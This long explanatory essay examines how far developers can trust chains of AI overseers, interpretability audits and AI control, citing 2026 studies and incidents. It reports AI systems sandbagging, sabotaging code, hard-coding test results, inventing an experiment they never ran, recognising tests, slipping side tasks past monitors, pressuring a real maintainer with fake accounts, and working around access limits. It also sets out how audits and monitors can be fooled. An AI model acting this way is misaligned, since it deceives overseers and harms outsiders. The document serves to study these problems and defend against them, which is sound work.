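In recursive oversight, the older model usually grades the newer one instead of writing its training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method. The student wrote its own answers to harmless questions, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability that the teacher would have chosen each word. Both came from the same original model, which gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions.

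| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% |
| Student that imitated the teacher's answers | 57.6% |
| Student whose own answers the teacher scored | 67.2% |
| Student whose own answers to mathematics problems the teacher scored | 24.5% |

In a related experiment, removing the student's misaligned answers before each update made no difference. But when an aligned teacher trained misaligned students, their misalignment fell close to the original rate. An aligned overseer can therefore undo some of the misalignment an earlier one passed on, so later generations need not be worse than their predecessors.

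In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) reduced the connection between judge and student to a single score per answer. The student wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's original model, and a prompt or extra training had given it a preference for one animal. It scored each list by how likely it would have been to write that list itself, and the student never saw anything the judge wrote. Kim and Choi compared pairs of students whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 48 settings, they could establish that the student's preference had moved toward its judge's.

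The effect was small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the students' choices rarely changed. With judges that favored harsh or rude answers, the students' choices shifted by one percentage point at most, and in some settings their underlying preferences moved away from the judges'. The experiment also scored answers by how likely the judge would have been to write them, whereas a company would normally have a judge rate how good they are. Still, the experiment shows that scores alone can pass a trait from judge to student. When Kim and Choi replaced the scores with a ranking of eight attempts, the effect persisted in both settings they tried.

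Other results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same instructions as its training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their figures may overstate the effect when all parameters are trained.

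*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model that it loves owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. That shift slightly changes which numbers the model writes, and a student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift. Different models represent concepts differently, so the same numbers don't push an unrelated model in the same direction. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can detect and block these transfers without making the student worse at its task. A company that used this method would add it to its trusted base.

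### Could an unrelated model break the inheritance?

Software engineers have an answer to Thompson's attack called diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s. Suppose they have the clean source code of compiler A and a suspect binary that A's makers say they built by compiling that source with A itself. The engineers bring in an unrelated compiler, B, and take three steps:

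1. They compile A's source with B.
2. They use the resulting program to compile A's source again.
3. They compare the result with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

The program from step 1 has different machine code from the suspect binary because B generates code differently. But it should behave as A's source specifies, so in step 2 it should produce exactly what an honest copy of A would produce. If the result matches the suspect binary, any back door in the binary is also in A's source, unless B carries the same one. B doesn't need to be perfect, but the engineers still have to read A's source, and the build process must give the same output every time.

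Models don't meet these conditions. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training code and data, and nobody can read those and tell how the model will behave. Subliminal learning makes this worse because data that looks harmless can carry a trait. An exact comparison wouldn't work either, because if the same model were trained under two different overseers, almost all the parameters would differ even if both were honest.

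In a looser version, the company could train one copy of Agent 5 under Agent 4 and another under a model from a different developer, then compare how the two behave on many tasks. If Agent 4 passes on a trait that only a related model can pick up, only the copy trained under Agent 4 should show it. Kim and Choi's results support this idea, since they detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, although those judges' scores still reflected their preferences. Blank and colleagues likewise found that an internal direction from one model, OLMo, did not help predict the numbers written by another, Qwen.

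Still, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* describes the evidence on transfer between different models as mixed. Developers also train on much of the same text, so unrelated models can share ordinary mistakes. If the two copies disagree, the company knows something is wrong but not which copy is at fault. A back door that opens only for a secret password would probably not show up in the comparison. An outside overseer is therefore worth having, mainly as protection against traits that spread within one family of models.

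### Can anyone certify the last overseer?

No other model has checked the last overseer in a chain, however long the chain is. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that adding more AI supervisors can never solve this. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

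Gumbau Mezquita extends the theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. If a rewrite can make a safe system unsafe, no procedure can decide in every case whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees only part of the system's behavior and can miss a violation in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to represent all of that behavior must itself be a general system, and Gumbau Mezquita assumes that it rewrites itself too. The theorem then applies to that supervisor, to its own supervisor, and so on without end.

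The mathematics rules out a method that works for every possible supervisor, but not a proof about one particular supervisor. Rice's theorem likewise did not prevent researchers from proving that seL4's code meets its specification. The mathematics therefore leaves open whether a chain of supervisors can have a guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of a fixed, finite system can be decided in principle, but adds that the work may be impossibly long.

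A company can also avoid the assumptions about supervisors. It can keep Agent 4 unchanged while it serves as overseer and test each replacement before using it. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small set of permitted changes to itself. An overseer also doesn't have to represent everything the other model might do, because it can require evidence that is easy to check, such as a formal proof. Gumbau Mezquita considers this a sacrifice, since the model could no longer take safe actions that it cannot prove safe. The company may be able to accept this limit for changes to training code.

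The company doesn't need certainty about every future version of its agents either. Its claim covers only the changes it accepts this month, and for a bounded task like this, evidence about probabilities may be enough. Other industries already set safety limits as rates. Engels and colleagues cite US limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one damaged core per 10,000 years for nuclear reactors. An overseer that misses one flaw in 1,000 would miss at least one in a test of 3,000 randomly chosen flaws about 95% of the time. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the true miss rate is below one in 1,000, as long as real flaws resemble those in the test.

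That condition leaves Gumbau Mezquita's argument with some force. For any fixed set of tests, one can construct a system that passes them all and misbehaves everywhere else. A hostile model that can recognize tests is close to such a system. Whether an actual model behaves this way is, as Gumbau Mezquita says, an empirical question.

Small risks also add up over a long chain. If each new generation brings an independent 1% chance of an undetected failure, the chance that none has occurred drops to about half after 69 generations. New evidence about the latest overseer would help the company notice such a failure, but more approvals from related models would not.

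### Should AI systems do alignment research?

Developers could also have AI systems work out how to make later systems safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for this in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Human researchers are slow and scarce, so if AI systems speed up the development of more powerful models while safety work still depends on people, safety work will fall behind.

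Carlsmith's goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), Jan Leike's term for an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, and is probably much easier. So people who could build a safe superintelligence on their own could build an alignment MVP first and then use its help. This is a good reason to think the approach is feasible if the larger problem is. But it doesn't show whether a particular system is safe enough to do the research, and developers have to get that evidence from existing methods.

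The trust needed at each step depends largely on whether people can evaluate the work. Carlsmith separates empirical research, where experiments can show whether a method works, from conceptual research, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He is more optimistic about empirical research and about work that formal methods can check. AI systems could use this kind of research to improve the tools for evaluating the rest. People could supervise throughout, perhaps stepping in only when they found a problem, so they would not have to hand over control to automate the research.

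There are serious reasons to doubt that alignment research can be safely automated. Experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and there are few examples to train on. Researchers evaluating a colleague's paper usually have reason to believe the colleague was trying to do good work, but they have less reason to believe this of an AI system. It may produce research that merely looks good to its evaluators, and if it has hidden aims, it may sabotage the work or deliberately do less than it can. Even a system that does the research well may arrive too late to finish it. Carlsmith still thinks safe automation has "a real shot" but considers failure plausible.

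In recursive oversight, an error in research can be worse than one in a single review. If Agent 4 overlooks a flaw, the company accepts one bad change, but if it designs a faulty test for hidden aims and the company adopts the test, every later agent may pass for the wrong reason.

The company could begin with research whose results its engineers can check. Suppose Agent 5 proposes a new test for back doors. The engineers can train several small models, hide back doors in some of them without telling Agent 5, and see which back doors the test finds. If Agent 5 instead offers a theoretical argument that its successors will never develop hidden aims, the engineers have no such experiment to run. They have to follow the argument themselves or trust Agent 5.

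## What must an interpretability audit get right?

Debate and recursive oversight evaluate a model mainly by what it writes. An interpretability audit also examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word of its answer. A model that keeps a hidden aim out of its answers may still be unable to keep it out of these computations. In the running example, the company could use an audit to find out whether Agent 5 meant to put a flaw in its change to the training code.

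### From the weights to a verdict

An audit begins with access to the model's weights, which is another name for its parameters. The auditors run the model on inputs of their choice and record its activations. These are far too numerous to read directly, so the auditors need tools:

- A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognize one property, such as deception, from examples of activations.
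- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. A person or another model then labels the features.
- A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
- Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations to show how the model's answers change.

The auditors look through the results for signs of a hidden aim, follow up anything suspicious, and reach a verdict.

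Anyone relying on an interpretability audit has to trust that its tool reflects the computation behind the model's answer, which is hard to establish. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) fed a model its own earlier analyses of 200 programs and trained probes on the activations. The probes detected quite accurately whether an analysis contained a given step, such as tracing how data moves through the program. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model had just read. The researchers then removed the pattern that one probe relied on, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The probe had therefore probably found something that influences the verdict, though its accuracy alone would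 not have shown this.

Labels can also mislead auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models with a pattern labeled "honesty", computed from pairs of honest and dishonest responses. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and an auditor who took the label literally would have believed them.

Even with accurate tools and labels, auditors see only what happens on the inputs they try, so a back door that needs a secret password may leave no sign in the activations they record. Auditors also have to understand what they see. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but the AI auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

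An interpretability audit has to examine the model that is in use. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, all the activations in the section on the model's internals came from an early snapshot, a copy saved partway through training. Even when auditors examine the final version, someone has to show that the company deployed those same weights.

### Finding a hidden aim and ruling one out

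An auditor who finds a hidden aim can often confirm it without relying on the tool that revealed it. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. An AI auditor that could only chat with the model discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features about AI governance and criticism of government, the auditor asked more about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. Once the model has shown its bias in conversation, the finding doesn't depend on whether the features were labeled correctly. Similarly, a proof found by an untrusted program can be accepted because other people can check it.

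If the verdict is that the model has no hidden aim, there is no finding to check. That verdict depends on every step of the audit having worked, including the steps that found nothing. The table compares the two verdicts for Agent 5. Its entries are inferences from how an audit works.

| Trusted part | For "Agent 5 has a hidden aim" | For "Agent 5 has no hidden aim" |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Needed only if nobody can confirm the finding another way | Must reveal any aim that exists |
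| Labels | Needed only if nobody can confirm the finding another way | Must not make an aim look harmless |
| Choice of inputs | One revealing input is enough | Must bring out any aim that exists |
| Auditor | Must not mistake an error for an aim | Must recognize every kind of sign |
| Match with the deployed model | Needed | Needed |

The base in the middle column is smaller only if other evidence confirms the tool's finding. If the only evidence against Agent 5 is a feature labeled "deception", the accusation still relies on the tool and the label.

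### Auditing games

Researchers test audits with games in which one team gives a model a hidden behavior and another team tries to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran this game with a model they had trained to exploit its scoring and conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers began to use AI auditors, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

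AuditBench extends this to 56 models, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and inserting weaknesses into code that scores other models. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which made the behavior harder to uncover. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

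| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that had the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

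The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The hardest group to audit had that stronger training and had learned from demonstrations. For this group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

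Some of these failures were the auditor's fault. In two thirds of the investigations where it had a tool for continuing passages but no helper model, it never used the tool. It also read about a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during conversations and mistook the enthusiasm for flattery. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of interpretability itself.

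AuditBench also doesn't test whether an auditor can correctly clear a company's agent, because every model had a planted behavior and the auditor had to name ten possibilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both innocent models and models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability, for example to hide dangerous skills. The red team built three innocent models and two that did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. To cause false alarms, the team could also give models odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

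The auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. The probes had correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model, but the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors could not tell which signals to trust. After 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

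Training worked better as a remedy for sandbagging than as a test for it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. A developer that gives every model this training before testing its abilities doesn't need to know which ones were sandbagging, so its claim about those abilities no longer depends on the auditors' judgment. The developer does need a correct demonstration of the same kind of task, since demonstrations of other tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked sandbagging may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

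### Why the automated auditor missed two saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. The audit examined behavior and not activations, but it shows how much can depend on the auditor. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations and wrote a report on each model. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

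Bowman identified all five models correctly. The automated agent alone, judged by its reports and average scores, exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged individual conversations with the other two, including some in which the models openly stated their intent to sabotage, but its summaries left those findings out. Averages can also hide a few bad conversations. If ten out of 2,100 score 10 for misbehavior and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.04. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

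The gap between one and three depends on which models the saboteurs are compared with. The two harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, so the saboteurs' scores stood out less. The scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal themselves, which made the game easier. Even Bowman missed some evidence. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors".

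### Behaviors that nobody planted

All these games use behaviors that researchers planted in a model, and a hidden aim that arose as a side effect of training could be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small part of a model's internals that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas an aim that developed more gradually might be spread more widely. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that a very simple probe detected almost perfectly when a model was about to write insecure code because of a planted back door. It was an open question whether such probes would catch deception that arose naturally.

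Sandbagging that no one trained into a model could also be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues' red team directly trained its models to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it first. A model that sandbags without such training may have to work out when and how to do it, and this planning could show up in its activations or its written reasoning.

The games are therefore better at exposing bad audits than at certifying good ones. An audit that misses a planted back door in code is a poor basis for clearing Agent 5, but finding ten planted behaviors shows only that an audit can find those ten, which the researchers had to think of beforehand.

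### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, now include evidence from the internals of models that nobody deliberately corrupted. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic started with conversations its monitoring had flagged as concerning. A Claude-based investigator used a natural language autoencoder to look for differences between the model's activations and what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

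In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its test runs, though it had no means of running the game. In the descriptions of its activations at those words, it was inventing the experiment. In another case, the model behaved well over many simulated months of helping a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the descriptions referred to a conversation written for scoring.

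Anthropic judged that none of these findings indicated significant misalignment. That judgment relies on the monitoring that chose the conversations, the tool that described the activations, and the Claude model that investigated them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes an earlier card for relying largely on evaluators from the audited model's family and for underestimating how often the model recognized tests.

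Test awareness matters because a hostile model could use it to pass an audit. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had significant rates of test awareness and did not always mention it. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the figures that Anthropic later published:

| Model | Audit conversations in which test awareness appeared to shape a choice |
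|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from a judge model, which rated each conversation from 1 to 10 for evidence that the model being evaluated privately treated the situation as a test. Anthropic counted ratings of 6 or more. As cheema points out, the card for Mythos 5.2 has little information on how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the results.

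Anthropic tried to measure how test awareness affected an earlier model's behavior by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. According to the card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, so its normal test results may have been too favorable. But suspecting a test may also be part of how the model recognizes a harmful request, in which case suppressing the suspicion would make the model less careful than it is in real use. The experiment also works only if the researchers found the right activity to suppress, and thezvi reports that the method reduced spoken awareness more than unspoken awareness.

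These measurements are still useful, because an audit of behavior alone would have missed that the model recognized tests without mentioning it. But they also make it harder to clear a model. The more often Agent 5 recognizes a test, the less we can infer from its good behavior in tests about how it behaves when working on the company's code.

### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read this chain of thought much more easily than activations. It supports an audit in two ways. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behavior is monitorable if someone who reads the reasoning and the answer can detect it better than a simple baseline would. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa.

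The first test was whether AI judges could spot errors in a model's security analyses. Three judges saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. They chose the right label ("correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect") in 42% of cases, while always choosing "correct" would have been right in 53%. Across three models, they labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one of these analyses, the model claimed that characters with the value zero would make a program overflow its memory. All three judges accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the first such character. The judges had all the information they needed, and a human expert with the same information agreed with the original human labels much more often. The judges' failure is therefore little evidence of whether the reasoning was faithful.

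A second study added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. In a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers the hints had changed. But seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact cause of the change, so the monitor's success did not show that the model's reasoning was faithful. It also did not show that the reasoning helped the monitor, since a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well.

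Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which model outputs or activations they examined and mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. This is close to listing the trusted base. It would also expose a common weak link. Some developers release only a summary of a model's reasoning, and a summary can leave out hesitation or a change of mind that a monitor would have wanted to see.

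For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found evidence on both properties. Some descriptions of activations suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it wrote its reasoning about whether to take it. If the descriptions are right, that reasoning was not faithful. In a different test, researchers told the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded about 25% of the time when its reasoning was hidden and 16 to 17% when the monitor could read it. Reading the reasoning apparently helped, but the model did just as well with its extended reasoning switched off, so it can do the task while giving the monitor little to read.

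### Estimating failures from the weights

If a model would cause a catastrophe in one of every billion uses, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of triggering one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use the model's weights to estimate how likely such failures are, without first observing one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, describes a plan that would replace the auditor's interpretation with a calculation.

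The calculation must never assume that cases nobody has examined resemble those that somebody has. ARC's researcher illustrates this with a problem about numbers. Let λ(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and suppose we want the average of λ over the first *N* = 2³⁰ numbers (about 1.07 billion). We check *m* of them. Ordinary sampling and ARC's alternative then give different estimates:

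sampling: (1/*m*) × the sum of the λ values we checked

ARC's alternative: (1/*N*) × the sum of the λ values we checked

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. If each even case counts as +1 and each odd case as −1, the sum is 40. Sampling estimates the average over all the numbers as 40/1,000 = 0.04 because it assumes that the other billion numbers follow the same pattern. The alternative method estimates about 0.00000004. It starts by assuming that the two cases are equally common and that knowing one number's value doesn't help predict another's, so every unchecked number adds zero to the expected sum.

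If that assumption is wrong, the estimate could be very poor. ARC's researchers expect every such failure to have a structural reason that someone could find and add to the calculation. For neural networks, they plan to record structure as training creates it, use it to improve the estimate of how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

So far ARC has an algorithm for a simple kind of network that estimates the network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling. This holds on average for networks with random weights, but the weights of trained networks are not random. ARC's researcher admits they don't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

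If the plan worked, we would no longer have to trust the labels on features or the auditor's judgment. We would instead have to trust the assumptions behind the estimate, the record of training, a description of the inputs the model will receive in use, and a mathematical definition of a catastrophe. ARC's researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align a model to, which includes choosing such definitions.

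### Can an audit rule out deception?

ARC watches training because its researchers doubt that finished weights always reveal enough. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. A neural network is also a program, and ARC's researcher says that if someone scrambled its weights this way, ordinary analysis of them "would be hopeless in the worst case".

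Developers who rely on audits make a more modest claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely" in its models. The alignment assessment alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely". The stronger conclusion also rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and a review of the actual training. The report lists unnoticed test awareness among its limitations, and argues separately that other safeguards might prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned.

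The two positions are compatible, because a method can be useful on models that come from ordinary training and still fail on weights that someone has scrambled. The disagreement is over how closely real models might come to resemble scrambled ones. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would hide a model's aims from a probe. But if developers train a model until the probe stops reacting, they reward any change that has this effect, including one that merely hides the aim. A company that wants to rely on an audit should therefore keep at least some of the audit's tools out of training.

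A rough calculation shows how much a clean audit could tell the company about Agent 5. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has a hidden aim before the audit, and *d* the probability that the audit would detect one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden aim after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 10%. The best detection rate that any tool achieved on one group of AuditBench models was 86.6%. At that rate, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 1.5%. At 22.2%, the average for the hardest group, a clean audit lowers the probability only to about 8%. If Agent 5 recognizes the audit and hides its aim completely, the probability stays at 10%. The company doesn't know which of these cases applies, and detection rates for planted behaviors may not carry over to its agent.

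The company can get more from an audit by asking a narrower question about each change. While Agent 5 works on the training code, software can record its activations and describe them to the engineer. If a description indicates that the agent knows a line will discard refusal examples, the engineer can read that line and test it, so the finding doesn't depend on the description being accurate. If nothing in the descriptions is suspicious, the engineer should review the change as carefully as before.

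## What does AI control trust instead of the model?

When an audit finds nothing, the company still doesn't know what Agent 5 wants. AI control addresses that situation by trying to restrict the agent's work so that the agent cannot cause serious harm even if it intends to. If that succeeds, the agent's intentions are no longer in the trusted base.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes control as the second of two lines of defense at Google DeepMind. The first is to train a model that has no harmful goals, and the second is to limit the damage if that training fails. The second line is borrowed from computer security and treats the AI system as an "untrusted insider", like an employee with a valid password who may be working for someone else. The Air Force panel of 1972 had the same worry about legitimate users who write hostile programs.

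The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) holds its own test environments to this standard. After an incident in July 2026, it wrote that the environments must keep models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected" (AISI, 2026). Control therefore also covers a well-meaning model that makes a dangerous mistake. But a hostile agent could still do poor work, so the company still relies on Agent 5 for the claim that the training code will get faster.

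### What enters the trusted base

| Trusted part | What has to be true of it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the agent's abilities | The agent can't do more than its tests showed | Stated by Clymer and colleagues |
| Reviewers, either people or weaker models | They recognize a harmful action and try to stop it | Inferred from the role of monitoring in Shah and colleagues |
| Isolation of the agent's computing environment | The agent can't reach anything it could harm without review | Inferred from AISI's standard |
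| Red team | It finds attacks as good as the agent's own | Stated by Clymer and colleagues |
| Response to an alarm | Someone stops the agent before it tries again | Inferred |

To estimate the agent's abilities, the red team first lists the ways the agent could do harm. It then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins that the agent should be able to complete if it could carry out the real plans. Developers train the agent on these tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it couldn't carry out the real plans either. For example, the company could ask Agent 5 to hide a flaw in an old copy of the training code and see whether the reviewers find it.

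Such an estimate is only as reliable as the test is similar to the agent's real work. Clymer and colleagues point out that the agent must remain unable to do harm for the whole period the claim covers, even if it learns or someone modifies it. They also doubt that a red team will find the best scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools. AISI reports that agents' measured abilities change when evaluators let them use more computing power. If Agent 5 had an hour for each proxy task but has a day for each real change, the tests may understate what it can do.

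To make up for some of a red team's weaknesses in tests of whether people could misuse a model, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the team full knowledge of the safeguards or weakening the safeguards. They also keep the team separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots. These methods apply equally well when the attacker is the model.

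The response to an alarm is easy to overlook, but it can matter more than the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose the reviewers catch 99% of attempts at sabotage, each attempt is independent, and Agent 5 submits 500 changes a month. If the company withdraws the agent the first time they catch it, sabotage succeeds with a probability of only about 1%, because the first attempt will almost certainly fail. If the company just rejects the bad change and lets the agent continue, the agent can try 500 times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then

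1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Replacing the agent with another copy of itself would give it a fresh start, so the company needs to withdraw every copy.

### Trusting a reviewer because it is weak

If the company doesn't trust Agent 5's intentions, it needs a reason to trust the model that reviews Agent 5's work. One possible reason is that the reviewer is too weak to scheme well. Clymer and colleagues describe inability arguments for systems that might cause a catastrophe, and the same reasoning can apply to a reviewer.

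To help Agent 5 deliberately, the reviewer would have to notice a hidden flaw, work out that letting it through would serve some aim of its own, and not report it. It would also have to keep reporting the flaws the company plants to test it, without knowing which flaws were planted. A model that can't plan this well can't carry out the scheme, whatever its goals. The company can check whether the reviewer is capable of this by training it to try, which is easier than testing its intentions.

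A reviewer that is too weak to scheme doesn't need a trusted predecessor to approve it. This is an advantage over recursive oversight, where the company trusts Agent 4 partly because earlier agents approved it. But the reviewer's weakness protects only against schemes that require planning. The reviewer can still make mistakes, and someone could have tampered with its training.

But a reviewer also needs enough skill to check an agent's work, and the skill required rises as agents improve. The skill level at which a reviewer could begin to scheme stays roughly the same. Once the required skill exceeds that level, any model able to do the job is also able to scheme. The company then has to choose between a weak reviewer that misses more flaws and a strong one whose intentions it must trust.

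A reviewer doesn't have to match the agent's ability immediately, because it can see all of the agent's work, use more computing time than the agent had, and reject anything it doesn't understand. But Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability widens, especially when the AI system works at a speed and scale that people can't match, so they plan to use both people and AI systems for oversight. If those overseeing systems are capable enough to scheme, we have to trust their intentions instead of the agent's.

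### Which parts failed in 2026

In the July incident, AISI was testing whether models could break into a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

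The isolation failed, although no agent escaped or tried to escape the sandbox, the sealed environment around the test. The sandbox was there to protect AISI's other systems, and AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI was therefore relying on the models not to harm outsiders, so their intentions were still part of the trusted base. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models' abilities grew.

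That reliance was misplaced. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack just as often. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

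Other parts of the arrangement worked better. AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The malicious code failed because a human maintainer, who was not one of AISI's safeguards, refused it. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Testing an agent alone may therefore underestimate what it can do, which is why Clymer and colleagues want developers to also analyze how systems interact.

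Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests. According to the instructions, the tests had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included, so the company did not discover one January incident until August.

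In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around limits on its tools and access to data. Some of the websites in the report belonged to US government agencies. The weakness here was in the restrictions on what the model could reach. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

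The December result casts doubt on isolation and on estimates of what models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through its hardest test network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

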